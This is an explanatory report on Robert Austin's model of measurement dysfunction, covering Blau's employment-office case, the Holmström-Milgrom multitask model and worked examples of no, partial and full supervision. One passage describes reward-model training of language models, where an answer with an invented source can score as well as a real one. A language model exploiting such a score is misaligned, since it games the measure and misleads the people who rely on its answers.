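# Robert Austin's model of measurement dysfunction: no, partial and full supervision

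## Austin's question and the employment agency behind it

Measurement dysfunction is the harm done when an organisation rewards employees according to measures of their work, and the figures improve while the work gets worse. Social scientists had been describing cases of it for about forty years when Robert Austin, then a manager at Ford, published a general explanation in 1996. Austin asked when measuring people's work makes the work worse, and concluded that this depends on which parts of a job the measure leaves out.

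### The employment agency

The case Austin returns to throughout his book comes from Peter Blau, whom the National Academy of Sciences (2024) counts among the founders of organisational sociology. *The dynamics of bureaucracy* (Blau, 1963), a revised edition of his first book from 1955, examines relations among the staff of two government agencies, one of them a public employment office. Its officials, called interviewers, had to talk to job seekers, find out which employers had openings, and refer suitable people to those employers.

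The employment office judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held. Phoning employers didn't add to that number, so the interviewers spent less time finding openings and making referrals, and more time interviewing. The count reflected their hard work, but an interview is of little use to a jobseeker if nobody has phoned an employer. V. F. Ridgway retold the case in a 1956 article on the side effects of performance measures. According to a summary of that article by Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, the interviewers hurried through their conversations and very few applicants got jobs.

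Interviewers who were rated on placements instead, meaning the number of people who got a job, concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed the service. This practice is known as creaming.

*Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2008), a blog post that shares its title with Austin's book, summarises his account of this second stage. The agency wanted people to still be in their jobs six months after being placed. Employers had filled their vacancies by then and saw no reason to answer questions, so management instead used the number of placements and the ratio between interviews and placements. Interviewers responded by placing unqualified candidates and destroying the records of interviews that had not led to a placement.

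Destroying records of unsuccessful interviews would raise an interviewer's success rate. Suppose an interviewer holds 100 interviews in a month and places 20 people, a success rate of 20 per cent. If the interviewer destroys the records of 50 of the 80 unsuccessful interviews, the rate becomes 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent, though no more people have found work. An interviewer judged by the number of interviews would have wanted to keep every record.

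The retellings differ in some details. Ridgway's version, as Martin gives it, includes the count of interviews and the hurried conversations. The 2008 post omits that earlier count but includes a placement ratio and destroyed files, which are missing from Ridgway's version. The two are compatible if they describe successive measures at one office. The shift of effort towards interviews is better attested, since Austin's own discussion of the case also focuses on interviewers who never contact employers. The evidence here for the destroyed files is a summary of a retelling, so it deserves less weight.

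### Austin's thesis and book

Austin worked for Ford in Europe while writing his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Theories of Measurement and Dysfunction in Organizations*, which he completed in 1995. Dorset House, which later published it as a book, describes the thesis as award-winning in *Understand the Sometimes Negative Effects of Performance Measurement Systems*. The thesis reached a wider public through Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister, two writers on software management. Austin had interviewed DeMarco for the research, but DeMarco had forgotten the interview by the time the finished thesis arrived unannounced at their offices a year later. The two read it, sent copies to colleagues who worked on software measurement, and pressed Austin to turn it into a book.

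In *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, Austin (1996) was puzzled that recognised experts disagreed so completely about measurement. Some thought it indispensable, others thought it inescapably harmful, and the two camps mostly ignored each other. Austin asked how organisations should use measurement to work better, why real organisations so often use it badly, so that their programmes fail or do damage, and what follows in practice from the answers.

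Austin approached these questions in three ways. He read across economics, management, statistics and even theatre. He built a mathematical model of the kind economists use, drawing on work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about jobs with several tasks. He also interviewed eight specialists in measuring software development, each with fifteen to thirty years in the field. Most of the answers come from the model. He used the interviews partly to check what practitioners believed, and he thought some of the specialists' advice could lead to failure.

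Austin deliberately looked for failures, because managers publicise their successes and forget the rest, and he wanted to find the pattern that failures share. This is a sensible way to learn how measurement goes wrong, but it cannot show how often it does. In their foreword, DeMarco and Lister call dysfunction the rule rather than the exception, which Austin's cases cannot establish.

### Principal, agent, customer

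Austin's vocabulary comes from agency theory, the branch of economics that studies arrangements between someone who wants work done and someone who does it. The principal is the party who wants the work done and sets the terms, such as an employer. The agent does the work and chooses how to spend effort on it, such as an employee. At the employment office, management was the principal and each interviewer an agent. (The word has nothing to do here with AI "agents", programs that carry out tasks on their own.)

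Employers measure work because employment contracts are vague. An employee agrees to act on the employer's behalf within certain limits, rather than to perform a list of specified acts, and neither side knows in advance exactly what the job will require. Over time the employee also learns things about the work that the employer doesn't know. The employer then has trouble telling whether the employee is doing what they agreed to do, and rewarding measured performance looks like a way to align their interests. American companies were increasingly using such rewards when Austin wrote. He cites a survey by the pay consultants Hewitt Associates in which the share of companies offering variable pay to all salaried staff rose from 47 per cent in 1988 to 68 per cent in 1993.

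Austin adds a third party to these two, the customer, whom the book's *Glossary* defines as the only judge of what the work is worth. The principal and the customer can be different people, so a principal may be content with a figure that does the customer no good. The definition is also a simplification, because at the employment office a jobseeker, an employer with a vacancy and the public that pays for the office could each claim to be the customer, and they might value different things.

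A dimension of effort is one of the activities or qualities that make up the work. For an interviewer, these include contacting employers, questioning applicants and matching the two. Some dimensions are critical, meaning that the work has no value to the customer if the agent gives any one of them no effort, however much goes into the others. Contacting employers is critical because, as Austin observes, interviewers who never do it produce nothing of value, even if they interview earnestly.

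The division of effort therefore matters as much as the amount, and more total effort can produce less value. An interviewer who works ten hours instead of eight but spends all ten on interviews has put in more effort and produced nothing that a customer wants. A principal who looks only at how hard people are working will miss this.

### What counts as dysfunction

Blau used the word dysfunction broadly, for consequences that conflict with socially valued objectives or make them harder to reach. Austin narrows it to organisations. In the book's second chapter, *A Closer Look at Measurement Dysfunction*, he calls an organisation's actions dysfunctional if they interfere with the spirit of its stated intentions, even when they satisfy the letter. For example, managers at Trans World Airlines raised profits, as the company had said it wanted, but Austin still counts the case as dysfunction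 because of how they did it.

Nobody can call a measure dysfunctional without knowing what it was for. A rising count of interviews is useful for working out how many desks an employment office needs, but it may be a very bad sign for someone who wants the office to find people jobs.

In the foreword, DeMarco and Lister turn the same idea into a formula. An organisation that cannot fully measure its goal measures a simpler parameter that seems to stand for it, hoping the goal will improve. They call it dysfunction when the parameter goes up "comfortingly" but the goal gets worse.

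"Worse" should mean worse than what would have happened without the measure, rather than worse than last year, because in a recession an employment office will place fewer people whatever it counts. Suppose an office would place 200 people a month if nobody counted interviews. If counting them raises interviews by half but cuts placements to 150, that is dysfunction. If placements instead rise to 210, when the same hours, better divided, would have produced 260, the count has led staff to misdirect and waste a good deal of effort, but the office is still better off than it was without the count. Austin's phrase about interfering with intentions could stretch to cover this second case too. It is clearer to keep "dysfunction" for the first, where the measure improves and the value it was meant to serve falls below what it would have been with no measure.

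Austin separates motivational measurement, which is meant to change how people behave, from informational measurement, which is meant to reveal what is going on without changing behaviour. The difference lies entirely in the use, so the same figure can be either. A figure showing that a software project is running late is informational if managers use it to decide when to add staff, and motivational if they use it to decide which project manager gets the largest rise.

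The people being measured know this. A manager may promise that a figure is only for planning, but unless trust is unusually high, staff have good reason to assume that someone will one day judge them by it, and to prepare. Ridgway had already noticed that employees read even purely informational measures as a sign of which parts of the job matter. Management writers were fond of comparing the manager to a pilot and the organisation's measures to cockpit dials. Austin suggests the comparison would be more accurate if gremlins worked the wing flaps and the fuel flow, and also controlled what the dials showed because they feared the pilot might replace them.

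Measurement can cause dysfunction even when no one intends to attach a reward to it. Austin imagines a system of grades for farm produce, meant only to give buyers and sellers a common language over the telephone so that buyers don't have to travel to inspect the goods. Some grades fetch a higher price, so farmers have a reason to grow for the grade, whatever the system's designers intended.

Austin sees two ways out of this. One is to make the measures so complete that nobody can get round them, which he treats as a special case. The other is to make certain uses of a measure impossible, for example through a workplace culture in which evaluating people by the figures is unthinkable. Without either, he expects dysfunction to accompany measurement. He quotes with approval a law that the psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s. Under this law, the more people use a social indicator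 to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor.

Austin's central claim is that when an employer rewards only some of a job's essential activities, employees shift their effort towards those, and their work can end up worth less than if nobody had measured it. Rewarding all of the essential activities, or none of them, avoids this particular harm.

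Readers have often taken away a stronger claim. *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2018), a blogger's summary, says that incentives will "necessarily" go wrong if any important dimension goes unmeasured, not just that they "can". But the second office above, with its 210 placements, still came out ahead when its measure left out an important dimension. How far Austin's argument supports the stronger claim depends on what his model assumes about employees who are paid a flat wage and left alone, especially how much they want to do the job well for its own sake.

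### Reward models

The same question arises for AI systems, because developers train many of them on a score. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to continue text from a very large amount of writing. This makes it fluent, but it does not make its answers helpful or honest, so developers often train a second program, the reward model, to grade answers. In the standard method, people compare many thousands of pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same request, and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a number, usually a higher one for the answer people preferred. A wider gap between two numbers means a more confident prediction of which answer a person would choose. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This repeats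 many times, and no person reads most of the answers. The score has the same role as the count of interviews at the employment office. If the people comparing answers had no time to check whether a quoted source existed, an answer with an invented source could score as well as an answer with a real one, and training on that score would not favour the real one.

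## How economists modelled jobs with several tasks

Austin started from two models economists had already built. In the older one, an employer buys a single kind of effort and decides how much of it to buy. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom added the choice of how to divide effort between activities, which the interviewers at the employment office faced.

### One kind of effort

Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, set out the basic problem. An agent chooses an act, and the act and luck together determine the payoff. The agent's fee can depend on the payoff but not on the act. If it could depend on the act, the principal would pay only for the act they wanted. Ross did not assume that the agent dislikes work. As Harris and Raviv (1979) pointed out, the two parties in his model disagree only because they have different attitudes to risk. For example, a cautious agent may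 turn down a gamble that the principal would take.

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, added a cost of effort, which the agent weighs against pay. A flat wage protects the agent from bad luck but gives no reason to work hard. Pay based on results encourages effort but exposes the agent to luck, and the principal has to compensate the agent for that risk. The best contract is a compromise between protecting the agent and encouraging effort.

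Holmström's example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks down. If the owner can watch the repairman work, the best arrangement is one unit of effort for a flat payment of 1/4. If the owner sees only how long the machine runs, pay has to rise with running time. The repairman gets 1/16 if the machine fails at once, 1/4 if it lasts half a unit of time, and more if it lasts longer. His effort still falls to half a unit, and the machine runs half as long on average.

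Austin calls this the Ross-Holmström model. It deals only with how much effort the principal should buy, given that effort costs money and the principal cannot see it directly. Holmström also proved that any extra information about effort, however imperfect, can make both parties better off if they write it into the contract properly. Another measure is therefore always worth having, leaving aside the cost of collecting it. But the model cannot explain what went wrong at the employment office, because an agent with only one kind of effort cannot direct it to the wrong thing.

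### The 1991 model

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) opened *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills being tested, and thought a fixed wage would be better. A model with only one kind of effort can produce the result supporters expected, but not the neglect that opponents feared.

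In the 1991 model, the agent chooses an effort vector t = (t₁, t₂, ..., tₙ), which lists the amount of effort put into each task. These efforts cost the agent C(t) and bring the principal an expected benefit B(t). The principal may be unable to observe the benefit but receives signals about effort. In the simplest version, each signal is the effort on one task plus a random error, so students' test results reflect both the teacher's effort and luck.

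Pay is linear, meaning a fixed sum plus a bonus rate for each point on each signal. The agent is risk-averse and values an uncertain wage at its average minus a risk penalty, which is half the wage's variance times r, the agent's aversion to risk. The principal doesn't mind risk. The fixed sum only divides the gains between them, so the best bonus rates maximise the benefit minus the cost of effort and the risk penalty. In setting these rates, the principal has to allow for the agent choosing whatever efforts suit the agent best.

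Holmström and Milgrom had shown in 1987 that a linear contract is the best one available if the agent works continuously and can see how the results are building up. This was their defence of linear pay, which looks like an arbitrary restriction because many real bonuses have thresholds and caps. The argument suits sales commissions or piece rates over a month or a year better than it suits a career.

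Tasks compete when effort on one makes it harder to add effort to another. For example, a teacher who has spent the day drilling arithmetic finds it harder to prepare a good discussion. Effort on one task can also make another easier, as when preparing one lesson helps the teacher prepare another.

### The best bonus when one task goes unmeasured

Suppose that a test measures the teaching of basic skills, task 1, and that nothing measures the teaching of higher-order thinking, task 2. As long as the teacher gives some effort to both, the best bonus rate on the test is

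a₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r s₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a₁ | bonus for each point of measured performance on task 1 |
| B₁, B₂ | what one more unit of effort on task 1, or on task 2, is worth to the principal |
| C₁₁, C₂₂ | how fast the cost of another unit of effort on a task rises as the agent does more of that same task |
| C₁₂ | how much effort on one task raises the cost of another unit on the other |
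| r | the agent's aversion to risk |
| s₁² | variance of the random error in the measure of task 1 |

If the school raises the bonus slightly, the teacher puts more effort into basic skills and, for each unit added there, withdraws C₁₂/C₂₂ units from higher-order thinking. Each added unit therefore brings the school B₁ minus B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, which gives the numerator of the formula.

This gain comes with two costs. The first is the teacher's cost of the added unit, which equals a₁ because a teacher keeps adding effort until the next unit costs as much as it pays. The second is the extra risk, which equals a₁ multiplied by r s₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂). At the best bonus, the gain equals the sum of these costs, and solving for a₁ gives the formula.

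The denominator reflects the old trade-off between effort and risk, so the bonus should be smaller when the test is noisier or the teacher is more cautious. A bonus can also draw effort away from unmeasured work. That danger appears in the numerator, and a more accurate test does not reduce it.

As an invented example, suppose the test is free of error, so that the denominator is 1, and that at the teacher's chosen levels of effort, another unit of effort is worth 6 to the school in basic skills and 8 in higher-order thinking. If the tasks do not interfere with each other, the best bonus is 6. If each unit added to basic skills takes half a unit from thinking, the best bonus drops to 6 − 4 = 2. If it takes three quarters of a unit, the best bonus is zero, even though the test is perfect and basic skills are valuable. If it takes nine tenths, the best bonus is −1.2, meaning the school should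 pay less for higher scores. In practice, a teacher could respond to a negative bonus by deliberately letting scores fall, and if the teacher loses nothing by doing so, the school should not set the bonus below zero. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger than 6.

In the extreme case, the tasks are perfect substitutes, so the teacher cares only about total effort and finds an hour of either task equally tiring. C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₂ are then equal, so the numerator becomes B₁ − B₂ and the denominator 1. Read literally, the formula gives a bonus of zero when the two tasks are worth the same at the margin, and a negative bonus when thinking is worth more.

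Holmström and Milgrom treat equally tiring tasks separately, because the formula relies on gradual adjustment, which breaks down in this case. If only one of two such tasks pays, the teacher spends every hour on it, so both get some effort only if the bonus is exactly zero. The formula also gives a bonus of zero once the school has chosen how to split the hours. On flat pay the teacher doesn't mind how the hours are divided, so the school can ask for the split at which another hour is worth the same in either task. B₁ then equals B₂, which makes the numerator zero.

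### Why flat pay can be best

Holmström and Milgrom prove a sharper result about a contractor renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worth nothing if the contractor entirely neglects these unmeasured qualities, which makes them critical in Austin's sense. Time spent on speed and time spent on care are perfect substitutes. Under these conditions the best linear contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk and the homeowner can measure punctuality perfectly.

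Suppose the contractor will happily work 40 hours a week for a flat fee. The homeowner can ask the contractor to spend 15 of those hours on careful finishing and 25 on keeping to the schedule, and the contractor has no reason to refuse. With a bonus for punctuality, the contractor might work 50 hours but would put all 50 into speed, and the job would be worth nothing. A penalty for punctuality is no better, because the contractor would then neglect the schedule altogether.

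The result depends on the 40 willing hours. Most earlier models assumed that an agent does nothing without a bonus. This assumption hardly matters with one task, because effort that the agent would supply anyway does not change the best contract, but it matters a great deal with several tasks, because a bonus can draw willing effort away from unmeasured work. If the teacher would never teach higher-order thinking without a reward, a bonus on the test could not reduce that teaching. The best bonus would then be B₁/(1 + r s₁²C₁₁), which is always above zero when basic skills are worth something.

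The argument for flat pay depends on people doing a fair amount of work without a bonus for each piece of it. Holmström and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy work up to some limit and that, within that limit, they don't care which task they do and are willing to follow the employer's wishes. But a teacher who finds drilling easier than discussion might quietly drill even on a flat salary.

In this model, having a measure never hurts an employer who sets the bonus correctly, because the employer can always set it to zero. Performance falls below what flat pay would achieve only when the employer sets the wrong bonus. Holmström and Milgrom were explaining why sensible employers often avoid bonuses, whereas Austin wanted to know why employers use measures that do harm.

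Holmström and Milgrom offered some evidence that employers behave sensibly. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue, before costs, while managers of company-owned stores in the same chains typically received no explicit bonus on sales or profit. This fits the theory, because a franchisee also has a stake in the store's long-term value, which a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect. The contractor case is less conclusive because, as they note, homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would make a punctuality clause hard to enforce anyway.

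If the tasks are separable, an employer can also divide them between workers instead of changing the bonus. One worker gets the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest, with weaker incentives. For example, one teacher could drill basic skills while another led discussions. This does not help when the same piece of work has both a measured and an unmeasured side, such as speed and quality.

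### Measures that point in a slightly wrong direction

A measure can cover every task and still give them the wrong weights. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay based on something other than the principal's real objective generally fails to produce the best possible effort, even when the agent is indifferent to risk. In an earlier version of his model, as Holmström and Milgrom describe it, the agent puts effort into the wrong situations. For example, a salesperson on commission might work hardest on days when sales come easily, including sales that earn the company very little. The principal's best response is to offer a weaker bonus than the one-task theory recommends.

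Feltham and Xie (1994) similarly called a measure incongruent if it does not reflect how much each task contributes to the firm's value. Thiele (2007), in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, notes that they used the term "window dressing" for effort that improves the measure but adds no value. He also cites a report that AT&T rewarded software engineers for the number of lines of code they wrote, and got programs that were longer than necessary.

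Thiele's model can be used to calculate how much a firm loses when its performance measure weights tasks wrongly. Suppose that a unit of effort adds 3 to the firm's value on one task and 1 on another, but the measure counts them equally. The agent divides effort equally, although a three-to-one split in favour of the first task would be best. With the most profitable bonus, the firm earns 80 per cent of what it could earn with a correctly weighted measure. If the measure reverses the weights, to 1 and 3, the firm earns only 36 per cent.

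Even this badly weighted measure leaves the firm better off than no measure, because Thiele's agent does nothing without a bonus. A model with that assumption can show wasted effort, but not a measure that makes work worse than having no measure at all.

### What Austin kept and what he changed

In his fourth chapter, *How Economists Approach the Measurement Problem*, Austin complains that many economic models are too simplified to take seriously as descriptions of real organisations, but he finds their ideas a useful starting point. He keeps an agent who wants money, dislikes work and needs more pay to work harder. He also keeps a principal who wants to maximise profit, which is the revenue from the agent's work minus the agent's pay. He writes in *Constructing a Model of Measurement and Dysfunction* that he needed a new model to go further than Holmström and Milgrom.

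In the 1991 model the benefit B goes directly to the principal, whereas Austin's principal earns revenue by raising the value of the work to the customer. Austin explains in *Designing Incentive Systems* that both principal and agent know what the customer wants, so neither can misdirect effort through ignorance. This is a strong assumption, and the blog post *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* objects that many companies keep knowledge of the customer inside a product management team, where the engineers doing the work cannot use it.

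Austin also gave the agent internal motivation, a wish to do work that serves the customer. Holmström and Milgrom's contractor will work 40 hours for a flat fee but doesn't care how to spend them, whereas Austin's agent, when left alone, leans towards the best mix, the division of effort that the customer would choose. A bonus for one activity can therefore damage this specific preference, not just a general willingness to work. Austin continued to think this assumption important. In *Performance-based incentives in knowledge work*, Austin and Larkey (2000) concluded that linking pay to measured performance works in knowledge work only if the workers are intrinsically motivated.

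Austin replaced linear pay with targets. Holmström and Milgrom's principal offers a rate for each point of measured performance, while Austin's can ask for a particular allocation of effort, such as 5 units on one activity and 3 on another. An agent finds 8 units on the first activity and none on the second just as tiring, since the total is the same, but the customer may find the result worthless. To enforce the target, the principal has to measure both activities. If the principal can measure only the first, the target can require the 5 units, but whether the agent also supplies the 3 depends on internal motivation.

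## The model step by step: no, full and partial supervision

Austin's model has a customer, a principal and a single agent, who divides effort between two activities. The principal can measure neither activity (no supervision), both (full supervision) or only one (partial supervision). Austin built the model to compare what the customer gets under each arrangement.

The book's fifth chapter, *Constructing a Model of Measurement and Dysfunction*, describes a model as a deliberate departure from reality. When a situation is too complicated to reason about with confidence, the modeller keeps a few details as assumptions and works out what follows from them. Austin did this with lines and paths on a diagram of effort. The numbers below come from an example invented for this report, not from Austin.

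### Two activities and the best mix

Austin's two activities are interviewing and referral, as at the employment office. In *A Summary of the Model* he concedes that most jobs are more complex, probably including the one Blau described. He uses two activities because that makes the model easier to explain, and notes that his arguments also apply to jobs with more.

Here a is the effort spent on interviewing, and b is the effort spent on finding openings and referring people to them. The pair (5, 3) means five units of a and three units of b. Each pair is a point on a graph, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis. Austin's same-value lines join points worth the same to the customer, just as contour lines on a map join places of the same height.

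In the example, the work is worth 2√(ab) to the customer. The points (4, 4), (8, 2) and (2, 8) lie on one same-value line, because a times b is 16 at each, which gives a value of 8. An interviewer at (8, 2) puts in two more units of effort than one at (4, 4), but the customer is no better off.

Now hold the total at eight units and change only how the interviewer divides them:

| Interviewing, finding openings | Value to the customer |
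|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 8 |
| (5, 3) | 7.7 |
| (6, 2) | 6.9 |
| (7, 1) | 5.3 |
| (8, 0) | 0 |

The best mix is (3, 3) for six units, (4, 4) for eight and (5, 5) for ten. Austin calls the line through all these points the best-mix path. The split doesn't have to be even. *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* uses an example in which the customer wants 40 per cent of the effort to go into cooking and 60 per cent into cleaning.

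Both activities in the example are critical, since the value is zero if either a or b is zero. The same-value lines on the map therefore never reach the edges, where one activity gets no effort.

Small departures from the best mix reduce the value only slightly. Moving one unit from (4, 4) to (5, 3) loses about 3 per cent of the value, whereas moving three units loses about a third. The size of the loss depends on how well one activity can make up for the other. Another customer might have no use for an interview without a matching hour spent on openings. For that customer, (5, 3) would be worth no more than (3, 3), and moving even one unit would lose a quarter of the value.

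### The agent and the principal

The agent in the example likes money, dislikes work and wants to serve the customer. *Bringing Internal Motivation into the Model* assumes that the dislike of work depends only on total effort, so an effort split of (5, 3) is as tiring as (8, 0). Holmström and Milgrom mostly make the same assumption.

The agent gives the customer's value a weight of 1, meaning that one more unit of value to the customer pleases the agent as much as one more unit of pay. The agent's satisfaction is therefore

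pay + 2√(ab) − cost of effort.

The first eight units of effort cost Austin's agent nothing. They represent the work a person will happily do for a wage, like the 40 hours that Holmström and Milgrom's contractor works willingly. The ninth and tenth units cost 1.25 each, and the agent can't supply more than ten.

Austin's own book gives a reason to doubt that the agent knows what the customer wants. *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* quotes Austin as noting that customers don't mention needs they expect any product to meet, or qualities they would like but haven't thought of. An agent who asks the customer and follows the answer faithfully could still end up off the best-mix path.

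*Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations, by Robert D. Austin* (2007), a review on Eric Nehrlich's blog, questions the assumptions about the agent more generally. The reviewer finds the model appealing but says Austin offers very little data to justify its assumptions. The reviewer has known employees who did not want to do the right thing for the customer, and adds that a recent graduate may know less about how to divide effort than a manager with twenty years' experience. In the model, principal and agent both know the best mix, so the point about the graduate matters more for Austin's advice to managers. The point about motivation does matter a great deal for the model, as the example will show.

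According to *Designing Incentive Systems*, the principal can compare the revenue and cost of every allocation of effort, and must account for the agent costing more as total effort rises. In the example, each unit of value to the customer brings the principal one unit of revenue. The principal must also pay for each activity measured and leave the agent at least as satisfied as a flat wage would, or the agent could refuse the new terms. The example keeps the arithmetic simple by assuming that a measure shows exactly how much effort went into an activity. Austin covers measures that depend partly on luck in an extension near the end of his book.

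### No supervision

With no supervision, the principal measures nothing. Pay cannot depend on performance that nobody observes, so the agent works alone at a flat rate, as *Three Ways of Supervising the Agent* explains.

The agent first decides how to divide the effort. All divisions of a given total are equally tiring and pay the same wage, so the agent, who wants to serve the customer, chooses the mix that is best for the customer. The agent then decides how much to do. With this mix, each unit of effort adds one unit of value for the customer, which is worth 1 to the agent. The first eight units cause the agent no disutility, so the agent works all of them. The ninth would cause a disutility of 1.25, which is more than the 1 it is worth, so the agent stops at (4, 4), and the customer gets a value of 8.

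The customer would prefer (5, 5), and so would the principal, who could sell the extra work. But the agent would have to put in all the effort for the ninth and tenth units and would receive none of the revenue. Austin's unsupervised agent does the right things in the right proportions but stops before the principal would like.

### Full supervision

Under full supervision, the principal measures both activities and sets a target that covers both, here (5, 5). The agent receives extra pay only for meeting the whole target, an arrangement economists call a forcing contract.

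At (4, 4) the agent's satisfaction, apart from the flat wage, is 8. At (5, 5) it is 7.5, which is 10 from the customer's value minus 2.5 for the two extra units of effort. The principal therefore has to add 0.5 to the wage for the agent to accept the target, or slightly more for the agent to prefer it. The value of the work then rises from 8 to 10.

The extra pay is much smaller than the cost of the extra effort because the agent also enjoys the improvement in the work. An agent who gave the customer's value a weight of only ½ would need 1.5 for the same two units. Internal motivation therefore makes supervised work cheaper and also keeps unsupervised work on the best-mix path.

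The target prevents distortion because an agent who delivered (8, 2) would not get the extra pay. But the principal must choose the target well, since a contract that demanded (8, 2) would enforce that bad mix just as effectively.

Full supervision requires a measure for every critical dimension, and a long list of measures can still miss some. Austin and Pat Larkey give an example in their chapter in Neely and Austin (2019). When managers at the employment office realised that counting interviews was doing harm, they expanded the system to eight measures, including the percentage of interviews that led to a referral. This seemed to work at first, but a repeat of Blau's study found that the interviewers had switched to more sophisticated ways of evading the measures, and adding many more measures did not stop them.

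One of these evasions was destroying records. Austin and Larkey quote this directly from Blau's book, which supports the story better than the later retellings do. In the model, a principal who "measures" an activity knows how much effort went into it. The destruction of records shows that this is a strong assumption, because eight figures that depend on slips the interviewers can throw away do not give the principal that knowledge.

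The principal also has to know which dimensions are critical. Austin and Larkey argue that this is especially difficult in knowledge work, where value comes mostly from handling ideas or symbols. The activities that matter may change as the work goes on, and some useful ones may be ones nobody anticipated. A software team might agree on a complete list of measures in January and discover in March that the product depends on solving a security problem the list doesn't cover. The measures that gave full supervision at the start would then give only partial supervision.

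### Partial supervision

Suppose the office measures interviewing but not the search for openings, and pays the agent a bonus of s for each unit of interviewing. The agent now gets both pay and the satisfaction of serving the customer from interviewing, but only the satisfaction from searching for openings.

If the agent works all ten units, whatever doesn't go into interviewing goes into finding openings, so b = 10 − a. The flat wage and the cost of ten units are the same however the agent divides them. The agent therefore chooses a to maximise

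2√(a(10 − a)) + s·a.

At the maximum, a small change in a makes no difference to this sum. Setting its derivative to zero gives the first-order condition

√(a/b) − √(b/a) = s.

The left-hand side is the rate at which the customer loses value as the agent moves effort from finding openings to interviewing. The agent minds this loss but earns s for each unit moved, so the agent keeps moving effort until the loss per unit rises to s. At (5, 5) the left-hand side is zero. The customer loses almost nothing when the agent first moves a little effort, so even a tiny bonus leads an agent with ten units of effort to leave the best mix. At (8, 2) the left-hand side is 2 − ½, so a bonus of 3/2 leads the agent to choose that mix.

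With a bonus of at least 7/12, the agent will work ten units. One more unit spent on finding openings is worth √(a/b) to the agent, which is 4/3 at a bonus of 7/12 and higher at larger bonuses, while the unit costs the agent 1.25.

| Bonus per unit of interviewing | Interviewing, finding openings | Measured score | Value to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (4, 4) | 4 | 8 |
| 7/12 | (6.4, 3.6) | 6.4 | 9.6 |
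| 3/2 | (8, 2) | 8 | 8 |
| 8/3 | (9, 1) | 9 | 6 |

The score rises with every increase in the bonus, but the value rises only at first, then returns to its starting level and finally falls below it. A manager who could see only the score would conclude that the largest bonus worked best, even though the customer would have been better off with no bonus.

If the principal replaces the bonus with a target of 6.4, 8 or 9 units of interviewing and measures nothing else, the agent meets the target and puts the remaining capacity into finding openings, so the allocations are the same as in the table. Austin uses "choice path" for the route the agent's allocation follows, and contrasts it with the "best-mix path", the route the customer would have preferred.

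The 7/12 bonus fits poorly with a summary of Holmström and Milgrom's work that Austin and Larkey wrote for the Neely and Austin collection. They say a flat fee is the best the principal can do when the measures are incomplete and the agent will do valuable work without a reward. That is true of the contractor renovating a house. But in Austin's model, the agent's internal motivation limits the drift toward measured work, so a modest bonus can bring in extra effort without distorting the mix of effort much.

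### Extra effort and distortion

Partial supervision helps if the extra effort adds more value than the drift away from the best mix takes away. In the example, going from eight units of effort to ten would add 2 to the value if the agent stayed on the best-mix path. With a bonus of 7/12, the drift takes away 0.4, which leaves a gain of 1.6. With a bonus of 3/2, it takes away 2, so the agent works a quarter harder for no benefit to the customer. With a bonus of 8/3, it takes away 4, which leaves a loss of 2.

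Total effort stops rising once the bonus reaches 7/12, because the agent has no capacity beyond ten units. Any further increase in the bonus can only change how the agent divides that effort. The loss also grows faster than the shift in effort. A shift of 1.4 units away from (5, 5) causes a loss of 0.4, while a shift of 4 units causes a loss of 4.

Now suppose that total effort is fixed at eight, perhaps because the office closes at a set hour and the interviewers already work without a break. A bonus of 3/2 then leads to (6.4, 1.6), which is worth 6.4. No extra effort offsets the distortion, so any bonus on interviewing alone, however small, makes the work worse.

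The measured score in this case is 6.4, the same as with the 7/12 bonus and ten units of effort. The work has improved from 8 to 9.6 in one office and worsened from 8 to 6.4 in the other, but the manager cannot tell from the number of interviews which office is which.

A bonus can also be too small to help when the agent has effort to spare. In the original example, a bonus of 0.4 doesn't get the agent to supply the ninth unit of effort, but it does shift the split of the first eight to about (4.8, 3.2), and the value falls to about 7.8. The agent starts to work harder only when the bonus exceeds 0.45. A manager who tried a small bonus first and gave up after slightly worse results would miss the range in which a bonus helps. That range ends at 3/2, and above it the value is below 8 again.

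The 7/12 bonus causes distortion but not dysfunction, because the customer gets 9.6 instead of 8. *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* would still call it dysfunctional, since the review uses the word whenever the agent departs from the customer's preferred ratio. With a bonus of 8/3, the score more than doubles while the value falls from 8 to 6, which is dysfunction by either definition.

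How much the agent cares about the customer is decisive. If that weight is halved to ½ and the rest of the original example is unchanged, the agent on a flat wage still works the eight free units at (4, 4), and the work is still worth 8. But the agent now minds the customer's losses half as much, so a bonus of only 3/4 produces the four-to-one split that previously took a bonus of 3/2. The agent also gets less out of an additional unit of work, so total effort stays at eight units. The bonus therefore leads to (6.4, 1.6), which is worth 6.4.

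A bonus above 1.05 will get this less motivated agent to supply the ninth and tenth units, but at that level the mix has shifted so far that ten units are worth at most 6.9. No bonus on interviewing alone can bring the value back up to 8.

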